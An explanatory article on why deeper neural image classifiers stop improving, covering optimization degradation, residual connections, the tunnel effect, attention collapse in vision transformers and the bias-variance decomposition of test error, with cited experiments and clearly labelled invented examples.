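# Why adding layers to a neural network can stop helping on real image data: overfitting, bias and variance

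## Depth, fitting and overfitting in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which apply many simple numerical operations arranged in layers. Their adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. A network's depth is the number of layers with learned weights that an input passes through in sequence. Between 2012 and 2015, the winning entries in the field's best-known competition went from 8 layers to 152, and adding layers seemed a reliable way to reduce errors.

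Past some depth, adding layers no longer reliably improves accuracy on new pictures, which levels off and sometimes falls. This is odd because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one by using the shallower network's weights in its early layers and having every extra layer pass its input through unchanged. The copy would make exactly the same mistakes as the original, so extra layers should at worst make no difference.

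That argument is about what a deep network can represent (its capacity). Training has to reach a particular set of weights in small steps, and it may reach neither the copy nor anything as good. It also uses only the training pictures, so a deeper network may end up with a function that fits those pictures better than the copy would but does worse on other pictures.

### What a layer does to an image

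A colour picture 32 pixels on a side is stored as 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional network has layers that apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights as its example. The layer multiplies each of the 75 numbers in one patch of the picture by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds a learned constant. The result is a single number, which is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of numbers called an activation map. Ten filters give ten maps and need only 760 weights and constants in total, because each filter is used across the whole image.

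*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) lists the steps that usually follow filtering. A rectifier replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of filtering layers would amount to one linear operation, and depth would add nothing. In some layers, max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map. The last few layers connect every unit to every output of the layer below instead of using sliding filters, and a final step turns the scores into a probability for each class.

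The second layer applies its filters to the maps from the first, so it responds to arrangements of the features the first layer detected. Each further layer draws on a larger patch of the original image. With L layers of K × K filters, the patch is 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels wide, so three layers of 3 × 3 filters cover a patch 7 pixels wide.

Zeiler and Fergus traced what activates each layer of an eight-layer network. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and layer 4 to more specific things like dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to entire objects, such as keyboards, in various poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training pictures, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. Features do progress from edges to objects, but not neatly. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit in the middle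 of another network that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

### Depth, width and residual connections

Width is the number of units in a layer, or the number of filters in a convolutional layer. A designer can divide a fixed number of weights among a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Su's *Statistical and Optimization Perspectives of Deep Learning* starts from the theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough. A deeper network can produce a more complex function from the same number of units. For example, when the input is a single variable, six rectifier units in one layer each add one bend to the curve, for six in all. If the units are arranged in two layers of three, each unit in the second layer bends the curve wherever its input crosses zero. That input already zigzags and may cross zero several times,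 so the network can produce more than six bends.

Depth can save weights in image networks too. Three stacked 3 × 3 layers cover the same patch as one 7 × 7 layer, but with C channels throughout, the stack needs 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C² (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Training CNNs and CNN Architectures*). None of this settles why deep networks do so well on real photographs, a question to which Su sees "no fully convincing answer yet". Adding layers at a fixed width also adds weights, so comparing depths this way changes both the depth and the number of weights.

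A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block learns only the change. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built the 152-layer competition winner this way in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In their design, a block whose weights are close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged.

### The image collections

Most studies of depth use one of three public image collections. Two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each hold 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 5,000 training images each. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, from beavers to lawn-mowers, with only 500 training images each, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 is harder because it has more classes to confuse and a tenth as many training examples of each.

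ImageNet is far larger. The version nearly everyone uses comes from its 2012 annual competition and has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. The organisers later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels. Many classes differ only slightly, and 120 are dog breeds.

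Networks usually take ImageNet pictures as 224 × 224 crops, which contain about 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR image. Experiments on ImageNet therefore need much more computation, which is a large part of why so much research on depth uses CIFAR. The organisers keep the labels of ImageNet's 100,000 test images private, so researchers mostly report error on a separate set of 50,000 labelled validation images in place of test error. They often also report a "top-5" error, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

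### Training, interpolation and overfitting

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a small batch of labelled images through the network, and a loss function measures how little probability the network gave to the correct labels. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, working from the last layer back to the first. Each weight is moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one full pass through the training images is an epoch. Zeiler and Fergus used batches of 128 images, which on ImageNet means roughly 10,000 updates per epoch. They trained for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card.

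Training error is the share of mistakes on the images used for training. Test error is the share of mistakes on images the network has not seen, which is what matters to a user. When training error reaches nearly zero, the network interpolates the training set. Interpolation does not guarantee low test error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks still fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set after every label was replaced with a random one. Such a network can only guess on new images, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives its test error as 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

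Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training images in a way that makes test error worse. Interpolation, or fitting the training images with no errors, does not always have this effect, and many networks that interpolate classify new images well. Many authors call this "benign overfitting". *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with a catastrophic kind, in which the model fits every training point but is wrong nearly everywhere else. Only the harmful kind counts as overfitting by the definition above.

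The older expectation was that test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. A model that is too small underfits, doing badly even on the training data. As it grows, test error falls for a while, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes double descent, in which test error may fall a second time once the model grows past the interpolation threshold, the size at which it first fits its training set perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that this also happens in simple linear models, so it does not require a deep network. A larger model is therefore not automatically worse, even after training error has reached zero.

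Many functions fit the same training set. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training method to produce some of these functions rather than others that fit equally well. Depth is one of the choices that affect this bias.

### Regularization and pretraining

Regularization is any change to training meant to reduce overfitting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero on each training step, and a related method skips whole layers at random. Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that keep their labels correct, such as flipping them left to right, cropping them or shifting their colours. Krizhevsky's page lists baseline test errors on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it.

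Regularization tends to raise training error because it makes the training set harder to fit. A researcher who sees higher training error in a deeper network should therefore first check that both networks had the same regularization. Augmentation can also mislead, though less seriously, because training error is higher when measured on the altered images than on the originals. A network that fits the original images perfectly may therefore appear not to.

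People with a few thousand images rarely train a deep network from scratch. They usually take a network pretrained on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that has the right number of classes, and continue training on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. Fei-Fei and colleagues recommend using a pretrained network to anyone with fewer than about a million images. They advise training only the new layer and freezing the rest when there is very little data, and updating all the layers when there is more.

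### Three ways added layers can fail

It is hard to tell why a deeper network has a higher test error without also looking at its training error. The invented numbers below show combinations of the two errors for a 20-layer and a 60-layer network trained on the same images.

| Pattern (invented numbers) | Training error, 20 → 60 layers | Test error, 20 → 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training error rises | 4% → 9% | 10% → 14% |
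| Training error near zero, test error rises | 0.1% → 0.0% | 8% → 10% |
| Both level off | 3.0% → 2.9% | 9.0% → 9.0% |

**Training error rises.** The deeper network does worse on the images it trained on, so overfitting cannot be the explanation, because a network that overfits does well on its training images. Some setting of the 60-layer network's weights reproduces the 20-layer network, so a solution with 4% training error was available, but training did not find it. The problem is in the optimization, and researchers call the effect degradation. Changing the architecture or the training procedure is the obvious thing to try, rather than adding data.

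Optimization has succeeded when a shallower and a deeper network both reach near-zero training error. If the deeper one has higher test error, it is overfitting. This usually suggests that its predictions depend more on which images happened to be in the training set, a sensitivity called variance. More training images, stronger regularization, starting from pretrained weights or using fewer layers may help.

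**Training and test error both level off.** This pattern is the hardest to interpret because it has several possible causes. The added layers may be passing their input through almost unchanged. The training recipe may limit how far the error can fall, for example when heavy augmentation keeps any network from fitting the last few per cent. The remaining mistakes may also come from the data, since some labels are wrong and some 32-pixel photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify. If training error has levelled off at zero, it cannot fall further, and only test error can still distinguish two depths.

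Real results can be harder to interpret than those in the table, because the reason extra layers stop helping can change as depth grows, even within a single family of networks. He and colleagues found that training error rose with depth in networks without residual connections. In the same paper, a residual network with 1,202 layers fitted its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new images than one with 110 layers. Test error also varies between training runs. Across five runs of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points between single runs at two depths could easily be chance.

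A common rule of thumb, taught by Fei-Fei and colleagues among others, is that a large gap between training and validation accuracy is a sign of overfitting. The rule is useful for judging a single network but can mislead when comparing networks of different depths. In the table's top row, the gap between training and test error shrinks from 6 points to 5 as layers are added, even though the deeper network is worse. A network that fits its training data perfectly always has a gap equal to its test error, whether or not a shallower network would have done better.

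## Added layers that train badly or go unused

### Deeper plain networks fit their training images worse

In 2015 He and colleagues trained plain networks, which have no residual connections, on CIFAR-10. They used the same training recipe for networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. The 56-layer network made more mistakes than the 20-layer one on both the training and test images, so the cause was not overfitting. A 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%.

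The effect was milder on ImageNet. A plain 18-layer network had a top-1 error (the share of images for which its single best guess was wrong) of 27.94% on the validation images, and a plain 34-layer network had 28.54%. The 34-layer network also had higher training error throughout training, so overfitting does not explain the 0.6-point gap. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem.

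A 34-layer network can compute the same function as the 18-layer network if each of its 16 extra layers computes the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A plain layer can do this because its input has already passed through a rectifier, so it contains no negative numbers for the next rectifier to set to zero. In a layer with 64 channels, each 3 × 3 filter has 576 weights, and it passes one channel through unchanged if the centre weight for that channel is 1 and the other 575 are 0. He and colleagues concluded that ordinary training could not find this solution, or one as good, in a feasible time.

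### How a residual block learns to do nothing

A residual connection makes it easy for added layers to learn to copy their input. A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input, y is its output, and F is typically two filtering layers with a rectifier between them. If the block's ideal output is H(x), F only has to learn H(x) − x because the connection adds x, whereas a plain pair of layers would have to learn all of H(x).

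If a residual block works best by passing its input through unchanged, then H(x) = x and F should be zero, which only requires weights of zero. Weight decay therefore pushes the block toward leaving the signal unchanged, whereas in a plain layer it pushes toward wiping the signal out.

The shortcut usually has no weights of its own, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of weights. With residual connections, the 34-layer network had a lower error than the 18-layer one (25.03% against 27.88%), and its training error was considerably lower too. At 18 layers the two designs were almost equally accurate, although the residual one trained faster. The shortcuts thus seem to have helped mainly by making the deeper network trainable. Error kept falling, though more slowly, in deeper networks built from three-layer blocks, to 22.85% at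 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152.

He and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer responded in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Layers in residual networks generally had smaller responses than layers in plain ones. The responses were smaller still in deeper residual networks, so each block in a very deep one makes only a small change to the signal.

### Signals that grow or shrink with depth

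An older problem with deep networks is that a signal can shrink or grow as it passes through many layers. If each layer multiplies the signal's typical size by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 layers. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the signal ends up about 117 times larger. Gradients can shrink or grow in the same way during backpropagation, which multiplies them layer by layer from the output back to the input. The early layers barely learn when gradients vanish, and training becomes unstable when they explode.

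Careful initialization fixes this at the start of training. If a unit sums n inputs multiplied by random weights with mean zero and variance s², the variance of the sum is n × s² times the mean square of the inputs. The rectifier then zeroes about half the values, which halves the mean square. The signal therefore keeps its size if s² = 2/n. For a filter with 576 weights, this gives an initial standard deviation of about 0.06.

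The weights change during training, so this balance may not last. Batch normalization restores it at every step. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

He and colleagues trained plain networks with both remedies and still saw degradation. They checked that the gradients had a healthy size and judged vanishing gradients unlikely to be the cause. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason for future work.

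In a plain network, the gradient at the first layer is a product of the derivatives of all the later layers. In a residual network, each derivative F′ in that product becomes 1 + F′, so part of the gradient reaches the early layers without passing through any weights.

Signals can then grow too large. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) explains how. If the blocks were linear, three of them would compute (1 + F₃)(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁) times the input, which expands into eight terms. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ terms, and their sum can become enormous. Dherin and Munn studied how to limit this growth by multiplying the output of every F by a constant λ. The terms that pass through k blocks then shrink by a factor of λᵏ, while their number grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. Setting λ = 1/n turns the growing sums into averages.

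They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10, 100 and 1,000 residual blocks. Without normalization or scaling, the 10-block network reached 85.2% accuracy and the deeper ones could not train. With λ = 1/n and no normalization, all three trained, but accuracy at 1,000 blocks was only 81.5%. The gentler scaling λ = 1/√n gave 88.0%, 89.0% and 86.8% at 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks, compared with 90.0%, 89.0% and 88.3% for networks with batch normalization. A residual network therefore needs some control of signal size, but not necessarily normalization.

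None of these recipes gained any accuracy between 10 and 1,000 blocks. However, memory limits forced Dherin and Munn to halve the width of the 1,000-block networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

### Training 3,002 layers

Residual connections did not completely eliminate degradation. Duta, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* that the original residual design performed worse on ImageNet with 200 layers than with 152. Top-1 error rose from 21.55% to 22.45%, and performance on the training images also worsened.

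Duta and colleagues traced the problem to the main path, which runs through all the shortcuts. In the original design, a rectifier follows every addition, so the main path has one rectifier per block, and each one sets negative values to zero. The pre-activation design moves the rectifiers off the main path, but then nothing normalizes the full signal as more blocks add to it.

Their own design is a compromise that splits the network into four stages and puts only one rectifier on the main path in each stage, however many blocks the stage contains. Batch normalization at the end of each stage stabilizes the signal. They also changed the shortcuts where the feature maps shrink, because the original shortcuts skipped three quarters of the values there.

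On ImageNet, the revised design's test error fell from 20.66% at 152 layers to 20.52% at 200 and 20.30% at 404. Training error also kept falling, so optimization was no longer the obstacle. But going from 152 layers to 404 lowered test error by only about a third of a percentage point while roughly doubling the number of weights.

Duta and colleagues trained even deeper networks on the CIFAR datasets. The table gives their test errors, and those for 164 layers are the best of five runs.

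| Test error | 164 layers | 1,001 layers | 2,000 layers | 3,002 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original design | 5.23% | 7.43% | failed to train | failed to train |
| CIFAR-10, revised design | 4.80% | 4.61% | 4.40% | 4.95% |
| CIFAR-100, original design | 23.86% | 26.98% | failed to train | failed to train |
| CIFAR-100, revised design | 22.26% | 20.92% | 21.12% | 21.46% |

The original design had a worse training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, another case of degradation. He and colleagues had fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly with 1,202 layers and a different type of block, so the depth at which the original design breaks down depends on details such as the type of block. In the revised design, training loss kept improving as depth increased from 164 to 3,002 layers.

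Test error did not keep falling with training loss. It was lowest at 2,000 layers on CIFAR-10 and at 1,001 on CIFAR-100. Duta and colleagues think the rise at 3,002 layers is probably overfitting, which fits the falling training loss. The standard deviation across their five runs at 164 layers was about 0.14 points on both datasets, so the 0.55-point rise on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be chance. The 0.2-point difference between 1,001 and 2,000 layers on CIFAR-100 could be.

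### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token gather information from all the others, and an attention map sets how much it takes from each. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own map, and then a small network processes every token separately. These blocks already have residual connections and normalization.

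In *DeepViT*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers with 12 to 32 blocks on ImageNet, keeping the width fixed. Accuracy stopped improving at 24 blocks, and the 32-block network did worse than the 24-block one.

Zhou and colleagues compared the attention maps of different blocks to find out why added depth had stopped helping. After the 17th block of the 32-block network, more than 90% of the maps were close to those of neighbouring blocks, which they call attention collapse. The features hardly changed after the 20th block. The late blocks mixed the tokens in nearly the same way, so they added little.

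Widening the tokens made the maps more varied and raised accuracy, but in a 12-block network, going from 256 numbers per token to 768 increased the number of weights from about 8 million to 86 million. Zhou and colleagues preferred a fix that adds almost no weights, which they call Re-attention. The heads within a single block produce quite different maps, and Re-attention uses a small learned matrix to blend them into new ones. This raised the accuracy of the 32-block network by 1.6 percentage points. The improvement is better evidence for their diagnosis than the widening experiment, because a wider network also has more capacity, which could raise accuracy by itself.

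*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) addressed the same problem with LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention step and each small network by learned numbers, one per channel, before the residual connection adds it to the main path. When those numbers are small, the block passes its input through almost unchanged. Dherin and Munn's λ plays the same role, but it is one fixed number for the whole network.

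The paper's other change is to the class token, an extra token that collects the information used to choose a label. Normally it passes through the whole network with the patches, so the same layers have to relate patches to each other and summarize the image. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes the new design, in which the class token enters only after the main stack. Two final blocks then update only the class token. With both changes, deeper image transformers trained more easily and gained accuracy from the extra depth.

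### Residual networks as collections of short paths

A network can train well and still make little use of its depth. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, started from the fact that a signal can go through the layers of each residual block or take the shortcut around them. Each block therefore doubles the number of paths from input to output, so a 110-layer network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths. Most of them pass through the layers of about half the blocks.

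Veit and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and then deleted single blocks without retraining. The error barely changed for most blocks and rose modestly for those that shrink the feature maps. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they removed more blocks, and also when they shuffled the order of the blocks. They compare this to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that vote, whose accuracy declines gradually as networks are removed.

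Veit and colleagues measured the gradient that reaches the input along paths of different lengths and found that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Long paths contribute almost no gradient even though there are many of them, and very short paths have strong gradients but are too rare to contribute much. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

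This also helps explain why deleting blocks does so little damage. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves only about one in 2,800 of the paths that pass through 27 blocks, but about a third of those that pass through five.

One experiment tested whether long paths were necessary for training by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, a procedure similar to the regularization method stochastic depth. The network's test error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant. All 54 blocks were used at test time, so the experiment does not show that a 23-block network would have done as well.

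*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives more direct evidence on that question. It put several sets of layers side by side in each block. A 14-layer version with as many weights as the 110-layer residual network of He and colleagues had a test error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 6.61% for the 110-layer network. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so width could replace much of the depth but not all of it.

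The comparison with an ensemble is loose, because members of a true ensemble do not share weights or feed into each other. In Dherin and Munn's expansion into a sum of paths, a path through two blocks applies a linear approximation of the later block to the output of the earlier one, rather than simply applying the two blocks in sequence.

### The tunnel effect

Layers can also go unused when earlier layers have already solved the task. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the output of one layer without changing the network. If a probe does well, that layer has already separated the classes.

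In a 19-layer plain network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached at least 95% of the whole network's accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. A 34-layer residual network needed 20 layers to reach that level on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. When the researchers made simple fully connected networks deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and all the extra layers joined the tunnel. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

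The tunnel layers mostly compress the features. Features of images from the same class move closer together with each layer, and the features end up varying in only about as many directions as there are classes. This resembles neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and these points spread evenly apart.

Compression does little harm on the original task, but it discards details that another task might need. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes' accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell.

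The trained network depends on the tunnel's weights, even though they change less during training than the extractor's. Resetting them to their starting values badly damaged the network. However, a shorter network trained from scratch performed about as well as the full one if it had at least as many layers as the extractor.

All these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the analysis with 64 networks and tested each network's features on eight other image collections. They measured accuracy at the layer just before the output as a percentage of accuracy at the best layer, and called the tunnel strong if this figure was below 80%. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels and 4 had practically none.

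Several conditions made the tunnel weaker:

- **More classes.** With 10,000 training images in total, dividing them into 100 classes instead of 10 greatly reduced the effect. Adding more images per class made much less difference.
- **Data augmentation.** Networks trained with random crops and flips retained 78% of their best accuracy on average, against 64% without.
- **Higher resolution.** In one example, raising the resolution from 32 to 224 pixels moved the start of the tunnel from layer 9 to layer 13. Averaged over many networks, the gain in retained accuracy was small.

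Depth made the tunnel stronger. A plain network with 11 layers retained 89% of its best accuracy, and one with 17 layers retained 69%. This gap overstates the practical harm, because retained accuracy only compares a network with itself. On a score that combines accuracy on the original and new tasks, the deeper network was only slightly worse, at 0.25 against 0.28.

The two studies got different results on what the late layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving a copy after each stage. Swapping the tunnels of the two copies barely changed accuracy. Harun and colleagues did the same with a residual network and 100 ImageNet classes. At 32 pixels, putting the second copy's tunnel into the first copy cut its accuracy on the first 50 classes from 64% to 38%, so the late layers had learned something specific to those classes.

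Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and two versions of a 50-layer residual network had a weak one. Every network they trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. Results on CIFAR may therefore exaggerate how much of a network's depth is wasted on larger, more varied datasets.

### Useful features before the output

Even with a very large and varied training set, the last layer may not be the best one to use. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained image models with up to about two billion weights on billions of captioned pictures. Training pulled the model's summary of each picture towards the summary of its caption and away from those of other captions.

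The model's final output was excellent for matching pictures to text, including classifying a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. For other tasks, layers in the middle were better, and the best layer differed from task to task. Some were as useful as a leading specialized model for answering questions about images, and others rivalled a specialized model at spatial tasks, such as detecting objects and estimating depth.

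Bolya and colleagues then used further training, which they call alignment tuning, to bring these features to the end of the network. For spatial tasks, much of the improvement came from training the output to match the model's own intermediate features.

The late layers of Perception Encoder appear to specialize in the training task at the expense of other tasks, whereas the late layers in the tunnel of a small classifier contribute little to the training task. Anyone reusing a deep network should therefore test several of its layers before concluding that a shallower network would be better.

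### Depth and low-rank solutions

The mathematics of matrix multiplication may be one reason for compression in late layers. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a simplified classifier in which training can set the features freely. The features then pass through L weight matrices with no rectifiers between them. The classifier is trained without weight decay, so any preference for one solution over another must come from depth and the training process.

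Neural collapse with K classes spreads the features over K − 1 independent directions, and the number of directions is called the rank. Garrod and colleagues showed that lower-rank solutions gain an advantage as layers are added, because they carry a larger signal through the multiplications. Suppose each matrix has a total size of 1, spread evenly over r directions, so that each direction has strength 1/√r. The product of the L weight matrices and the feature matrix then has a total size of r^(−L/2).

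With ten classes and four weight matrices, neural collapse has nine directions and a total size of 1/81. A solution with only two directions has a total size of 1/4, about 20 times larger. Larger scores make the network more confident on images it already classifies correctly, which lowers the training loss.

However, the classes then sit closer together. When ten classes are spread evenly around a circle, neighbouring classes are 36 degrees apart, while neural collapse puts about 96 degrees between any two. Garrod and colleagues proved that with three or more weight matrices and at least four classes, neural collapse is no longer the best solution by the measure that training favours in the long run. It is still a stable solution, and training can end there.

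Width works against this effect. In a wide network with random starting weights, all the directions begin to grow at nearly the same rate, which steers training towards neural collapse. This may be why neural collapse is common in practice even though depth favours a different outcome.

Garrod and colleagues also added fully connected layers with rectifiers to the end of a 20-layer residual network. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank of the final scores fell as they added layers and generally rose as they widened the layers. The effect of depth was weaker on CIFAR-10. Among 45 networks trained on MNIST, those whose scores had lower rank tended to do worse on new images.

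That is a correlation. The theory also leaves out residual connections, which Garrod and colleagues suspect may help keep neural collapse common. In the simplified model, both kinds of solution classify every training image correctly, so training error does not distinguish them.

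## How test error divides into bias and variance

When a deeper network overfits, researchers usually blame high variance, meaning that its predictions change too much with the training sample or the random starting weights. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks, each trained on a different sample. For squared error, the expected test error is exactly the sum of bias, variance and a term for unreliable labels, so researchers can measure how much each contributes.

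### Deriving the terms

Take one new image and one class, say "cat". Let y be 1 if the image's label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, and let f be the probability that a trained network gives to "cat". Another training sample or random start would produce a different f, and m is the average of f over all of them. Some images are ambiguous, so let p be the chance that a labeller would call this one a cat. Then

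y − f = (y − p) + (p − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms vanish on average, because y − p and m − f both average zero, p − m is a constant, and the label of a new image is independent of a network that never trained on it. That leaves

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − m)² + average of (f − m)²

The label noise is p(1 − p), the squared bias is (p − m)², and the variance is the average of (f − m)². Summing each term over the classes and averaging over the test images gives its value for the whole test set.

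No classifier can remove the label noise. If four in five labellers would call an image a cat, even a perfect network, which outputs 0.8, has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on that image.

In practice nobody knows p. In CIFAR and ImageNet, each image has a single "one-hot" label, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Researchers therefore usually compute the squared bias as (y − m)², using the label y in place of p. On average this equals p(1 − p) + (p − m)², so the measured bias includes the noise, p(1 − p). Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) note in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* that this amounts to assuming noiseless labels. The noise adds the same amount to the measured bias of every network, so it does not affect comparisons on the same test images. Wrong labels in the training set can affect such comparisons, because they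 change the networks themselves.

### An example with six networks

Suppose the true class of an image should get probability 1. Three shallow networks and three deep ones, each trained on its own sample, give that class the invented probabilities below. The errors are calculated for the true class only.

| | Shallow networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true class | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 |
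| Average probability | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Squared bias | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.08 |
| Expected squared error | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Networks that choose the true class | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The deep networks have lower bias but higher error, because their extra variance adds more error than their lower bias removes. Averaging their three predictions removes the variance, giving a prediction of 0.7 and an error of 0.09.

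The last row assumes that a network chooses the true class whenever it gives that class a probability above 0.5. The shallow networks are then always right and the deep ones are right two times in three, a much bigger difference than between 0.16 and 0.17. Accuracy does not split into bias and variance as neatly as squared error does, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls.

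Variance can improve accuracy even as it raises squared error. Suppose there are two classes and three networks each give the true class a probability of 0.4, so all three are wrong. If they gave it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, the average would still be 0.4 and the mean squared error would be 0.02 higher, but one network would be right. The share of mistakes still can't exceed four times the mean squared error, because a network that chooses the wrong class gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, and so has a squared error of at least 0.25.

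### What the average runs over

Two networks can differ because they trained on different images, or because they started from different random weights and received the images in a different order. Neal and colleagues separated these sources by training networks from several random starts on each of several training sets. The spread among the predictions of networks that share a training set is the variance due to optimization. Averaging those predictions for each training set and measuring the spread of the averages gives the variance due to sampling. The two add up to the total variance.

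Definitions also differ in what changes from one training set to the next. In the random-design version, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) used in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, each new training set has new images as well as new labels. The fixed-design version keeps the same images and changes only the random noise in their labels. Fewer things vary, so the variance is smaller, and any error caused by an unlucky choice of images counts as bias. (A later passage in the paper by Yang and colleagues has this the wrong way round.)

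The choice between a fixed and a random design can change how bias appears to vary with model size. Theoretical studies with a fixed design found that bias rises to a peak at some model sizes, while Yang and colleagues, using a random design, found that it falls steadily as networks widen. Experiments on photographs nearly always use a random design, because a fixed one would need several independent labels for each training image.

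### Estimating bias and variance from one dataset

Bias and variance are defined over many training sets, but a researcher usually has just one. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves of 25,000 and trained a network on each. They did this three times, which gave them six networks for each width they tested.

If N networks are trained on separate parts of the data, the variance estimate for an image is the sum of the squared distances between each prediction and their mean, divided by N − 1. Dividing by N would underestimate the variance on average, because the predictions lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With two halves, the estimate is half the squared distance between the two predictions. Yang and colleagues averaged this estimate over the splits and the test images, then subtracted the average from the total squared error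 to get the squared bias.

The difference matters for small samples. The example above treated the three deep networks as the only ones that training could produce. If they were a sample from a larger population, the variance estimate would be 0.24 / 2 = 0.12 rather than 0.08, and the squared bias estimate would be 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05.

To check their method, Yang and colleagues split the data into two parts and estimated bias and variance separately on each. The bias estimates differed by 0.6% and the variance estimates by 3%. The estimates describe networks trained on 25,000 images, a drawback that is harder to avoid, since variance is generally higher with less data.

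The bootstrap avoids shrinking the training set. Neal and colleagues drew 50 samples with replacement from the full training set, each as large as the original, and trained one network on each. These samples overlap heavily because each contains about 63% of the original images, so the networks are probably more alike than networks trained on separate samples would be. This would make the variance look smaller than it is.

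### The version for cross-entropy loss

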